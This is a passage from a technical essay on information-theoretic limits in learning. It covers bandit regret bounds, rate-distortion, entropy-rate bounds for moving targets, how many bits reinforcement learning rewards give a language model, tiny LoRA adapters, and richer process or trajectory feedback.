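- If the learner gathers at most R bits about the best arm, its regret in the hardest problems is at least of order √(KT · log₂K / R). If R is zero, it grows in proportion to T.
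- If the best arm has a prior entropy of H bits, the regret is at least of order √(KT · H / log₂K). This assumes that the learner gathers some minimum amount of information.

The second bound is smaller than Russo and Van Roy's upper bound by a factor of √log₂K, which is about 1.8 for ten arms and 3.2 for 1,024.

More bits go with less regret in the first formula and with more regret in the second, because the two formulas count different bits. H is how much the learner has to find out, and R is how much of that it has found out so far. A problem with a larger H usually takes longer to learn, so the learner loses more. The average loss is 3.5 for eight boxes (3 bits) and 511.5 for 1,024 boxes (10 bits). On the same problem, though, a learner that gathers its bits sooner tends to lose less. In the game with an inspection, one learner has all 3 bits after the first round and loses 1, while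 the other has 0.544 bits after the first round and ends up losing 3.5.

The entropy bound cannot hold for every prior. The eight-box game starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, and its regret stops growing at 3.5, but the bound keeps growing with T. The bound makes more sense as a statement about the hardest problems with a given entropy.

The upper bound that Shufaro and colleagues pair with their first result has a more serious problem. It limits the regret of Thompson sampling with R bits in total to at most log₂K · √(KT/2R). Consider a learner that sees only its first reward in the box game. It has 0.544 bits, and from then on it loses 0.75 per round on average. After 1,000 rounds it has lost about 750, but the formula allows only about 257. The proof uses R, a total over the whole game, as if the learner gained that much in every round. The lower bound doesn't have this problem, but it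 is weak for such a learner. Fano's inequality already implies that a learner whose total stays well below log₂K keeps making mistakes, so in the hardest problems its regret grows in proportion to T rather than √T.

Their experiments do support the general relationship. In one, seven arms gave a reward 45% of the time and an eighth gave one 55% of the time. They ran Thompson sampling, EXP3 and APS on 200 random versions of this problem, and the algorithms that gathered information faster had less regret. In another, they ran Thompson sampling with three priors of different entropy, and it had less regret when the entropy was lower.

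They also tried the idea on 200 multiple-choice questions at a time, with a small and a large language model. A correct answer earned 1 and each use of the large model cost 0.1. Their policy measured, in bits, how far the small model's probabilities for the four answers were from a uniform guess, and used a threshold on this number to decide which questions to give to the large model. They compared it with a policy that gave the large model the same number of questions at random. With Gemma 2B as the small model and Mixtral 8x7B as the large one, the regrets were:

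| Share of questions for the large model | Chosen by bits | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 44.5 |
| 70% | 32 | 35.6 |
| 90% | 26 | 27 |

Choosing by bits was better each time. Shufaro and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows as the large model answers more questions, but in these results it shrinks from 6.5 to 1. It has to disappear when the large model answers every question, because the two policies are then identical. The experiment shows that a model's uncertainty is useful for deciding when to ask for help, but it doesn't test the formulas, since neither model learns from the rewards.

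### Learning only what is worth knowing

A learner often needs fewer than H(A*) bits to act well. If two arms differ in mean reward by a thousandth of a point, finding the better one takes an enormous number of pulls and gains almost no reward.

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with approximate descriptions, measures how many bits an approximation requires. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, give the standard definition. For a source X, an approximation Z and a penalty d(X, Z) for using Z in place of X,

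R(D) = the smallest I(X; Z) for which the average of d(X, Z) is at most D.

In the box game, let X be the prize's location, let Z be the box the learner opens, and let the penalty be 1 for a wrong box. The fewest bits that allow a given rate of success are then:

| Chance of opening the right box | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.49 |
| 90% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 2.89 |
| 100% | 3 |

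Choosing the best action with 90% probability requires a quarter fewer bits than choosing it with certainty. The reduction can be much larger when many actions are almost equally good.

Dong and Van Roy (2018), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, used this idea to improve the regret bound. They divide the possible environments into groups, such that acting as if one member of a group were the truth loses at most ε per round when the truth is another member. Let ψ be the group that contains the true environment. Then

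Regret(T) ≤ √(Γ · I(θ; ψ) · T) + εT.

A larger ε means fewer groups and fewer bits to learn, but a larger loss in every round. The learner doesn't need to know about the groups. The proof compares ordinary Thompson sampling with an imaginary learner that aims only for the right group. Thompson sampling loses at most ε more per round and gains at least as much information about the group. Aiming for the exact environment therefore does little harm here, even when the environment contains far more bits than any learner could collect.

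For a linear bandit with d features, suitably scaled, this gives a bound of d√(T ln(3 + 3√(2T)/d)), which doesn't depend on the number of options. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,060. In this case the earlier bound of √(d·H(A*)·T/2) is lower unless there are more than about 10¹⁹ equally likely options, but it grows without limit as options are added. The new bound therefore matters most for continuous choices, such as a dose or an angle.

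A learner can also aim for a target that needs fewer bits, as Lu and colleagues advise. In satisficing Thompson sampling, which *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes, the designer chooses a tolerance and the learner looks for any action within that distance of the best. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the learner makes more of this choice itself. In every round, it uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm to compute the target that needs the fewest bits for its expected loss, given what the learner knows so far. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) compares these targets with a hand-made one, the first arm on the list within ε of the best. For bandits with 50 arms, the computed targets gave substantially better performance for the same number of bits. The comparison covers only the targets at the start of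 learning.

Arumugam and Van Roy apply the same approach to environments where actions have lasting consequences. In their example, each action affects many separate tasks at once, and the nth task gives a reward of at most 1/n. With 1,000 tasks, the first 100 account for 69% of the highest possible reward, but an agent using posterior sampling still tries to learn all 1,000. Their algorithm draws an environment from the agent's beliefs, replaces it with a simplified version, and follows the policy that is best in that version. The simplification keeps as few bits as possible while keeping the error in predicted rewards within a set limit. They prove a regret bound that a designer can use either to find the simplest model for a given acceptable loss or to find the best model for a given learner capacity.

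### When the target moves

If the best action can change, the learner never finishes. Min and Russo (2023), whom Shufaro and colleagues cite, extended the information-ratio analysis to this case. The derivation is the same, except that the learner now has to follow a whole sequence of best actions, one for each round. The entropy of that sequence keeps growing, and its average growth per round is called the entropy rate. Replacing H(A*) with the entropy of the sequence and dividing by T gives

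lasting regret per round ≤ √(Γ · entropy rate).

Suppose there are ten arms, and before each round there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the best arm changes to one of the other nine. The entropy rate is about 0.0146 bits, or 0.0101 nats, and the lasting loss is at most about 0.22 per round. If the chance of a change is 1 in 100,000, this bound falls to about 0.027. If the target is fixed, the loss per round approaches zero.

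A learner cannot avoid some lasting loss when changes matter and it can discover them only from its rewards. In the extreme case, the prize moves to a random one of the eight boxes before every round, and no learner can expect to succeed more than one time in eight. But a high entropy rate does not always mean a large loss. If one of two arms, chosen at random each round, is better by a thousandth of a point, the entropy rate is a full bit per round, yet a learner that always pulls the same arm loses only 0.0005 per round on average. Tolerating small errors therefore also helps when the best arm changes.

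### What good performance implies about information

Conversely, a learner that opens the right box 90% of the time, averaged over the prize's possible locations, must have at least 2.25 bits of information about where the prize is, however it got them. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, call this minimum the bit-equivalent of a level of reward. It is the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A that earn that reward on average. By the data-processing inequality, the learner's history must contain at least that many bits about θ.

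With K arms, the bit-equivalent never exceeds log₂K, because that many bits can identify any arm. Zhu and Van Roy constructed an environment, the insatiable linear bandit, in which more reward always requires more information. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The learner turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise.

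They prove that each unit of expected reward in this environment requires at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, of information about the switches' values. A learner that turns on n switches without knowing anything about them loses n on average. Having I nats of information about the values improves its expected reward by at most √(2nI). Its expected reward is then at most √(2nI) − n, which is highest at n = I/2, where it equals I/2. An expected reward of ρ therefore requires at least 2ρ nats. Learning which of the first m switches have positive values and turning on exactly those takes about 7.6 bits per unit of reward.

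The figure of 2 nats is specific to this environment. It would change if rewards were measured in different units, and with finitely many arms there is no such per-unit figure. Thompson sampling fails here because, in any environment it draws, infinitely many untested switches appear worth turning on. A version that starts with only the first few switches and gradually considers more acquires useful information indefinitely.

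This also holds when rewards are bounded. Zhu and Van Roy consider a variant in which the sum of the values determines the probability of success. Reaching a 99% success rate then takes at least 11.3 bits, and reaching 99.9% takes at least 17.9. The minimum rises by 6.6 bits each time the failure rate falls by a factor of ten.

An older result, by Touchette and Lloyd (2000), concerns controllers that make a system's state more predictable. Let X be the state before the controller acts and C the controller's action. Then

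reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without observing the state + I(X; C).

The first term on the right allows for any initial distribution of states. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of eight slots on a ring, and a controller can only rotate the ring. Without information, no rotation reduces the 3 bits of uncertainty about where the ball ends up. If the controller learns which half the ball is in, it can always bring the ball to the same half, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. But if it can tilt the ring so that the ball rolls to the lowest slot, it removes all 3 bits without observing anything. Good control is therefore evidence of information only when the system couldn't have been controlled blindly. The bound also covers only a single step, and it concerns predictability rather than success, since a controller could reliably bring the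 ball to the wrong slot.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an optimal policy reveals about the environment over many steps. Their environment has n states with m actions in each, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The reward depends only on the state and is not the same in every state. The prior is uniform over all possible transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, an optimal deterministic policy carries exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. This holds whether the agent maximises total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or long-run average reward.

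The proof relies on symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ deterministic policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of its actions with those of a second policy's actions in every state where they differ creates an environment in which the second policy is optimal. The prior assigns both environments the same probability, so each policy is equally likely to be optimal. Learning which one is optimal therefore provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits. With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, which gives 3 bits.

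Relabelling the actions must leave the prior unchanged, but the prior doesn't have to be uniform. Someone who already knows that "left" usually moves the agent left has a different prior, and may learn much less from seeing an optimal policy. In general, if there is only one optimal policy, the information equals the entropy of that policy, which is H(A*) with a whole policy as the action.

Harwood and colleagues present n log₂m as the minimum content of an "implicit world model", but a full model contains much more. With 100 states and four actions, specifying the policy takes 200 bits, while describing the environment takes 39,600 independent transition probabilities. They contrast their theorem with earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group, which showed that one can recover approximate values for all the transition probabilities from a policy that can achieve a wide enough range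 of goals. An agent with a single goal needs only the best action in each state.

The theorem also requires the policy to be exactly optimal. In a typical environment from the uniform prior, every action can lead to many different states, so the expected next reward differs little between actions. With 100 states, its standard deviation across actions is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the rewards themselves. An agent that picks its actions at random has none of the 200 bits, yet it earns only about a tenth of a standard deviation less reward per step than the optimal policy.

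## How many bits does reinforcement learning give a language model?

Reinforcement learning also improves language models a great deal, seemingly from few bits of feedback. A model may write thousands of words and get back a single "right" or "wrong".

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it gives the tokens in its vocabulary. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in existing text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this on a smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. For maths problems, the grader is often a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches a stored solution and 0 if it doesn't. Each answer is an episode, and its tokens are the trajectory. The hidden target is whatever determines the rewards,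 which in this case is the list of stored solutions.

### How a right/wrong reward changes the weights

The aim is to raise the average reward, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes as (1/B) Σ R(xᵢ, yᵢ) for B prompts xᵢ and the model's answers yᵢ. The grader gives no hint about how to change the model's weights, so trainers use a policy gradient. Once the model has written an answer τ, the training program computes

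S = ∇ log π(τ),

where π(τ) is the probability that the model writes τ. S is the direction in which to move the weights to make this answer more likely. The program multiplies S by the advantage A, which measures how much better the answer did than expected, and moves the weights a small step along G = A·S. A positive advantage raises the probability of the whole answer, including any bad step that happened to do no harm, and a negative one lowers it.

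To estimate the expected reward, many trainers have the model answer the same problem several times. The best-known algorithm of this kind is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *MIRL* (2026), a training method for models that read images, calculates each answer's advantage with the common formula A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the answer's reward, μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the weights.

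### At most one bit per episode

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab wanted to explain why reinforcement learning works so well with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model and trains a small adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each large weight matrix. The rank is the width of the thin matrices, so at rank 1 one is a single column and the other a single row.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) starts from the observation that S depends only on the model and on what it wrote, so S adds no information about the target to the history. The data-processing inequality and the chain rule then give

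I(θ; G | history) ≤ I(θ; S, A | history) = I(θ; A | S, history) ≤ H(A | history).

An advantage with k possible values has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits. Each episode therefore provides O(1) bits, regardless of the answer's length or the model's size. With a right/wrong reward, the limit is one bit per episode.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one experiment on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 answers to each. The roughly 320,000 rewards provided at most one bit each, or 320,000 bits in total. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, has about 3 million parameters. Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so this adapter could hold about 6 million bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers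 per question. Those 5.3 million episodes provided at most 5.3 million bits, and Thinking Machines Lab predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. Supervised examples take far more capacity to memorise, around 1,000 bits for a single 1,000-token answer by the company's estimate of about one bit per token.

G carries at most one bit about the prize, even though it consists of millions of numbers, one for each trainable weight. Suppose a model answers the eight-box problem with a long essay that ends in "box 3". The training program can compute S exactly before anyone grades the essay. The grade then determines which of two possible updates is made, which conveys at most one bit, here 0.544. The millions of coordinates determine how the update changes the model, and they may change it a lot. Someone who hadn't read the essay could also learn much about it from them, but nothing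 about the prize beyond what the grade shows.

This reply works only if the trajectory information is zero. A coding agent that reads error messages from its tests also gets trajectory information, so G can provide more than one bit per episode. Thinking Machines Lab limits the claim to policy-gradient methods, because a learner that also trained itself to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode.

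### Grading in groups

Dividing by the group's standard deviation lets the advantage take many more values. With 32 answers and right/wrong rewards, a single advantage has 63 possible values, which could in principle encode almost 6 bits. But the program computes all 32 advantages from the 32 rewards, so together they can't contain more information than the rewards. They contain slightly less, because the advantages are the same whether every answer was right or every answer was wrong.

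For problems with one correct answer, the limit is much lower than one bit per reward. If the model's 32 attempts at a problem produce only five different answers, at most one of the five can be right, so there are six possible patterns of reward, which carry at most 2.58 bits. Even if all 32 answers differ, there are only 33 patterns, or at most 5.04 bits. For 10,000 MATH problems with 32 attempts each, the limit is therefore about 50,000 bits, compared with 320,000 at one bit per reward.

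*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Qi Lu, 2025) summarises another limit, from Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*. In Lu's summary, an advantage that covers a whole episode provides at most log₂ B bits, where B is the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's proof contains the same expression, but there B is the number of levels to which one rounds the advantage, and only that definition gives a general limit. For a batch of 256 right/wrong rewards, using the batch size allows 8 bits per episode, although each reward carries at most one. For finely graded rewards, it can give too low a limit. If three answers score 0, x and 1, the advantage of the middle one depends on the exact value of x, so it can carry far more than log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The batch size doesn't give a limit for the whole batch either, since 256 answers to different problems, each with an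 even chance of being right, can provide 256 bits.

### Small adapters against full training

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in reinforcement learning on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The lab avoided Alibaba's Qwen models in this test because they had been pretrained on data that improves their maths, making it harder to see what reinforcement learning taught them. At the best learning rate for each method, even a rank-1 adapter reached the same accuracy as full training. In a larger test with Qwen3-8B on harder problems, the learning curves for adapters of different sizes and for full training were almost identical, and both methods taught the model to backtrack and check its work. But in supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

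The argument predicts this contrast, but the contrast doesn't test the figure of one bit per episode. A rank-1 adapter with room for 6 million bits would also have been large enough if every episode had provided ten.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a more direct test, in which a small neural network had to memorise one number between 1 and N. Supervised training took 2 episodes for every N. With a right/wrong reward, the network needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500, so the number grew roughly as N^0.89. Each of these counts is higher than the N tries that random guessing without memory takes on average. The post takes the exponent below 1 as a sign that the network did slightly better than random search, but the exponent is below 1 because the episodes beyond N made up a larger share of the total when N was small.

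For N = 100, the same post compares 6.6 bits from a supervised example with 1 bit from a reward. The first reward provides only h(1/100), or 0.081 bits, which fits the slow learning better. The post's attempt to repeat the test with a language model failed because only 3 of 120 runs converged, so the result applies only to the toy problem.

### The pass rate

At a pass rate of p, a right/wrong reward provides at most h(p) bits, where h is the binary entropy function. An example answer can provide far more. If the model gave the correct answer probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits.

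| Pass rate p | Reward, h(p) | Correct answer, −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 |

At a pass rate of 0.1%, the answer provides almost 900 times as much information as the reward. The reward's information also arrives unevenly. A success reveals 10 bits and a failure 0.0014, and a model that makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of never succeeding. If it makes 32 attempts per problem, 97% of these groups of attempts contain no right answer, and GRPO learns nothing from them. This is a good reason to train on problems that the model solves about half the time. Training a model by having it play against a copy of itself has a similar advantage, because each side wins about half the games.

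On a chart with a logarithmic scale for the pass rate p, the range where rewards can compete takes up only a small space at one end. This scale makes sense if each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of training. People usually support that assumption with scaling laws, but these describe a model's prediction loss, not its pass rate. A scale based on the error rate would stretch out the range of pass rates from 90% to 99%.

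The last row of the table can't be a fair comparison. Anyone who knows the correct answer can work out the reward, so the reward can't be more informative than the answer. The entropy h(p) in one column averages over right and wrong guesses, while −log₂ p in the other covers only the case where the answer with probability p is correct. A fair comparison has to average over every possible answer, and the result depends on how many answers there are.

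Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer and its confidence is justified. If there is only one alternative, "wrong" reveals it, so the reward and the correct answer both provide 0.47 bits. If the other 10% is spread over 1,000 alternatives, the correct answer provides 1.47 bits on average, compared with 0.42 for the reward on an answer the model draws at random. With 1,000 equally likely answers, the figures are 10 and 0.011 bits, exactly as in the table. The objection therefore removes the apparent advantage of rewards at high pass rates and leaves their disadvantage on hard problems with many possible answers. (For maths problems, all these figures are usable information.)

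### Bits per token

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) takes the length of the answers into account. Identifying one of 100,000 tokens takes about 16 bits. If the model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. Once it can also use the preceding text, Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an answer of more than 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens before it succeeds or fails gets at most a millionth of a bit per token.

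To check the 3-bit figure, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. At 30 bits per parameter, this gives 3 bits per token. But networks seem to store far less than their file size suggests. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small model to memorise random tokens and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have stored only about 0.4 bits per training token, which would still put pretraining thousands of times ahead of reinforcement learning.

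Ord warns that these are upper limits and that the model may learn much less in either case. He also notes that many of the bits in internet text are of little use to anyone. His best guess is that reinforcement learning works anyway because it produces deep skill in the tasks it trains on, though little breadth beyond them.

### Thirteen parameters

Rank 1 is the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, built much smaller ones with a method they call TinyLoRA:

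W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the main directions of the original weight matrix W, and the P matrices are random. All of these stay fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₖ. Different layers can share the same numbers, so the whole adapter can have as few as one parameter.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K. The model went through the problems three times, writing four answers to each, and got a reward only for an exact match. For every adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best average over three runs. They repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning on example solutions:

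| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The 7,500 problems, with four answers in each of three rounds, produced 90,000 rewards and so at most 90,000 bits. Because each problem has one correct answer and the model made twelve attempts at it, 13 outcomes are possible per problem, which lowers the limit to about 28,000 bits. Under either limit, the adapter could store less than 1% of the information the rewards could have provided.

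The 208 bits are an upper limit. Tan and colleagues found that LoRA adapters store between 2 and 3.4 bits per parameter on a small model. At that rate, 13 parameters would hold between 26 and 44 bits, although they didn't test adapters this small.

Morris and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes updates that are "fundamentally more information-dense". A simpler reading is that the two methods optimize for different things. A 208-bit adapter that scores 91% exists, so the adapter's size doesn't explain why supervised training scored lower. Supervised training adjusts the adapter's 13 numbers to reproduce the wording of the example solutions, and the values that do this best may not produce the most correct answers. Morris and colleagues expect that the result might change if the examples came from the model's own output.

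Another table in the same paper shows a gain on GSM8K of 3.6 percentage points instead of 15. For these results, the researchers trained on 8,523 harder problems, with eight answers to each, and tested on six benchmarks. The same Qwen model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% after training 13 parameters, compared with 91.7% after full training. The starting and full-training scores come from an earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues. The model started at 76% in the first experiment, so the test conditions must have differed, and the prompt or the required answer format probably accounts for much of the difference. Training the 13 parameters in that experiment may therefore have partly taught the model how to present an answer.

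The harder benchmarks are better evidence that tiny adapters can do more. The average score across all six benchmarks rises from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% for full training. But Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version of the model specialised for mathematics, achieved less than a third of its possible gain with 196 parameters. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

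Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already have the knowledge to solve these problems and only have to change their style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They add that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and that their results cover only mathematics.

### Why a few bits can do so much

It is odd that reinforcement learning works so fast when rewards carry so little information. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) points out that it often brings strong gains within ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. He is also puzzled that supervised training on a model's own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives the model something to learn from every token.

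Counting rewards instead of steps explains some of this puzzle. Ten steps of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero included 5,120 rewards. Suppose a model can answer in two styles, one of which is right 76% of the time and the other 91%. By the same calculation as for two arms of a bandit, telling which rate a style has, with a 5% chance of error, takes only about 27 to 35 attempts. Learning which of the two styles is better provides at most one bit, but using that style can raise the score on every problem of that kind.

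Someone had to use the rewards to select the successful answers, so by the data-processing inequality these answers can't contain more information about the target than the rewards did. They usually contain less, because the selection discards the failures. Counting a bit or more for each of their tokens confuses the length of the text with the amount of information it contains about the target.

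Millidge speculates that rewards supply few bits, but that those bits are relevant to the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to a given task, so for that task it is noise. He compares reinforcement learning to the end of pretraining, when trainers lower the learning rate and the model suddenly improves because its updates are less noisy. He also thinks that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does, so it could not teach a model language from scratch. Trainers therefore use "mid-training" on text that resembles the task, which raises the pass rate and leaves fewer bits for the rewards to supply.

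Millidge calls the reward bit "all signal", which is too strong, as he partly concedes in a footnote about its high variance. When a model reaches the right answer by luck, the reward reinforces its mistakes along with everything else it did. Measurements from late 2026 allow a partial test of both his ideas.

Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how much an update changes a model's predictions compared with a random update of the same size, a ratio he calls leverage. In released models, reinforcement learning moved the weights by about a thousandth of their total size, with a leverage of roughly 400 to 1,500. Supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 15%, with a leverage of 5. Long stretches of pretraining moved them by more than a third, with a leverage of about 1.

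These numbers fit the idea of a short, well-aimed step, and the last one fits Millidge's picture of pretraining as mostly noise. However, leverage usually falls as a supervised update grows. At equal distances, reinforcement learning updates had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of supervised fine-tuning on a comparable model, so most of the hundredfold difference comes from how far each method moved the weights. Leverage also includes changes that make the model worse. High leverage is not specific to learning from rewards, since the highest value, over 22,000, came from direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers without grading new ones.

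In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) measured how far they could compress a trained adapter before it lost more than 10% of what it had gained from training. With the same maths data, the adapter for Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.41 bits per value and the one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed 1.03. This supports the idea that the number of bits depends on the starting model as well as the task. But each adapter has about 40 million values, so the totals are roughly 16 million and 41 million bits, far more than 208. These figures depend on the compression method, and a better method might need far fewer bits. All the adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't show how many bits an update from reinforcement learning needs.

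One experiment by David and colleagues does support Millidge's claim that extra bits can be harmful. They trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with correct final answers but explanations from other problems, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Compressing the adapter raised accuracy to 82.9%, higher than before training. A rank-1 version of the adapter scored 81.4% with one bit per value and only 39.6% with 16 bits. Most of the benefit came from shrinking the update, which weakened its harmful parts. Because the researchers corrupted the data on purpose, it is unclear how much ordinary supervised training suffers from the same problem.

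### Facts the model cannot guess

The limit on bits has its clearest consequences for facts that a model can't work out. Suppose a model answers without looking anything up and gets 320,000 right/wrong rewards. No training method can then reliably teach it a random million-bit file, however large the model is, because there are 2^1,000,000 possible files and at most 2^320,000 possible reward sequences. The limit doesn't determine how much the model's score can rise.

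The connection is tighter when performance is measured by how well a model predicts. In an experiment in *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026), adapters that stored 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits reduced the total prediction penalty by 1.1, 1.9, 3.6 and 5.8 bits. Each adapter could reduce the penalty by at most the number of bits it stored, plus 0.37 bits for correcting a poor starting guess.

A model may also learn less than the upper limit allows. Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using 2,000 training problems and three passes. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 77% to about 94% with both methods. They measured how much better each adapter predicted its training answers than comparable new ones, and subtracted the result for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits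 specific to its examples, and GRPO stored about 57. This counts memorised examples and leaves out whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, so it doesn't measure the useful bits Millidge has in mind.

GRPO could store some of these answers because the model already produced most of them. In another task, Tan and colleagues hid secrets in the training data that the model could not work out from the question, such as a two-digit code for a made-up user or an eight-digit number. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of the bits in the eight-digit numbers, while GRPO stored none of either.

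The limit explains the failure on the eight-digit numbers but not on the two-digit codes. There were about 90 million possible eight-digit numbers, and the model made at most 384 attempts at each target without ever guessing correctly. The model made 1,536 attempts at a two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training data, while a learner that never repeated a guess would have needed at most 100. It guessed some codes correctly several times, and after the first reward the history of attempts and rewards contained the whole code. Even the code with ten rewarded attempts became only 0.48 bits easier for the model to predict, so GRPO did poorly on these codes because it retained little of the information it had received.

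## Can richer feedback get around the limit?

A right/wrong reward carries at most one bit, but other feedback on an attempt can carry much more. A grader can mark every step, a stronger model can score every word, and a computer can return an error message. Such feedback raises the limit but does not remove it. If F is all the feedback the learner receives on an attempt τ, whether a reward alone or something richer, F can add at most H(F | τ, history) bits about the target.

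### What each kind of feedback can carry

Take a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that writes an answer of 1,000 tokens in 20 steps. The upper limits per episode are:

| Feedback | Bits at most |
|---|---|
| One right/wrong reward | 1 |
| A right/wrong reward for each step | 20 |
| An error message of 50 tokens | 830 |
| A teacher's probability for every possible token at every position, in 16-bit numbers | 1.6 billion |

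Real feedback usually stays far below these limits. Suppose each step has a 95% chance of being right if all earlier steps were right, and is always wrong otherwise. After the first mistake, the learner can predict the remaining marks, so the 20 marks together provide at most 3.7 bits on average. A single mark for the final answer provides at most 0.94 bits.

The figure for the teacher is the least realistic, because a teacher can't pass on information it doesn't have. In the eight-box game, a teacher that has the prize's location can reveal all 3 bits through the probabilities it gives for the box number. If it has only the learner's information, its probabilities reveal nothing about the prize, even when given to many decimal places.

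The information in an error message is harder to measure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a message that reports a division by zero at line 73 and shows the input the program was processing. A reasoner with unlimited computation could run the program on that input itself, so it would learn only that the hidden tests include this input. A real model may not be able to trace the program reliably, in which case the message contains much more usable information.

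### Working out the steps from the total

Process feedback, which gives a separate reward for each step, has a higher limit than outcome feedback, which gives a single reward for the whole episode. A learner may not need the extra bits if it can work out the value of each step from the whole-episode rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies a learner that sees its states and actions but receives only the sum of the rewards in each episode. One of its examples is a self-driving car, since few people would agree to score every moment of a drive. The learner can treat each episode as an equation. If using action a twice and action b once scores 1.1, and using a once and b twice scores 1.3, then a is worth 0.3 and b is worth 0.5. When the rewards are noisy, the learner uses least squares to find the values that best fit the totals from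 many episodes.

If the learner also knows how its actions change the state, it faces a linear bandit problem. Each policy is an option, its features are the expected numbers of times it takes each action in each state, and the unknown weights are the rewards. For S states, A actions, H steps and K episodes, Efroni and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm has regret of at most order SAH√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. However, computing the algorithm's next policy is intractable. A practical version based on posterior sampling has a bound of order (SA)^(3/2)·H√K, which is about six times as large with 10 states and four actions.

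Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that can't choose its episodes. It has a fixed dataset of n trajectories from some earlier policy, each with its total reward. The learner fits a reward function to half of the totals, uses it to fill in a reward for every step in the other half, and then runs any standard algorithm for process feedback. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted reward of a new policy is at most of order

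H^(3/2) · √(C · ln(M/δ) / n),

where M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new policy visits any combination of state and action more often than the earlier policy did.

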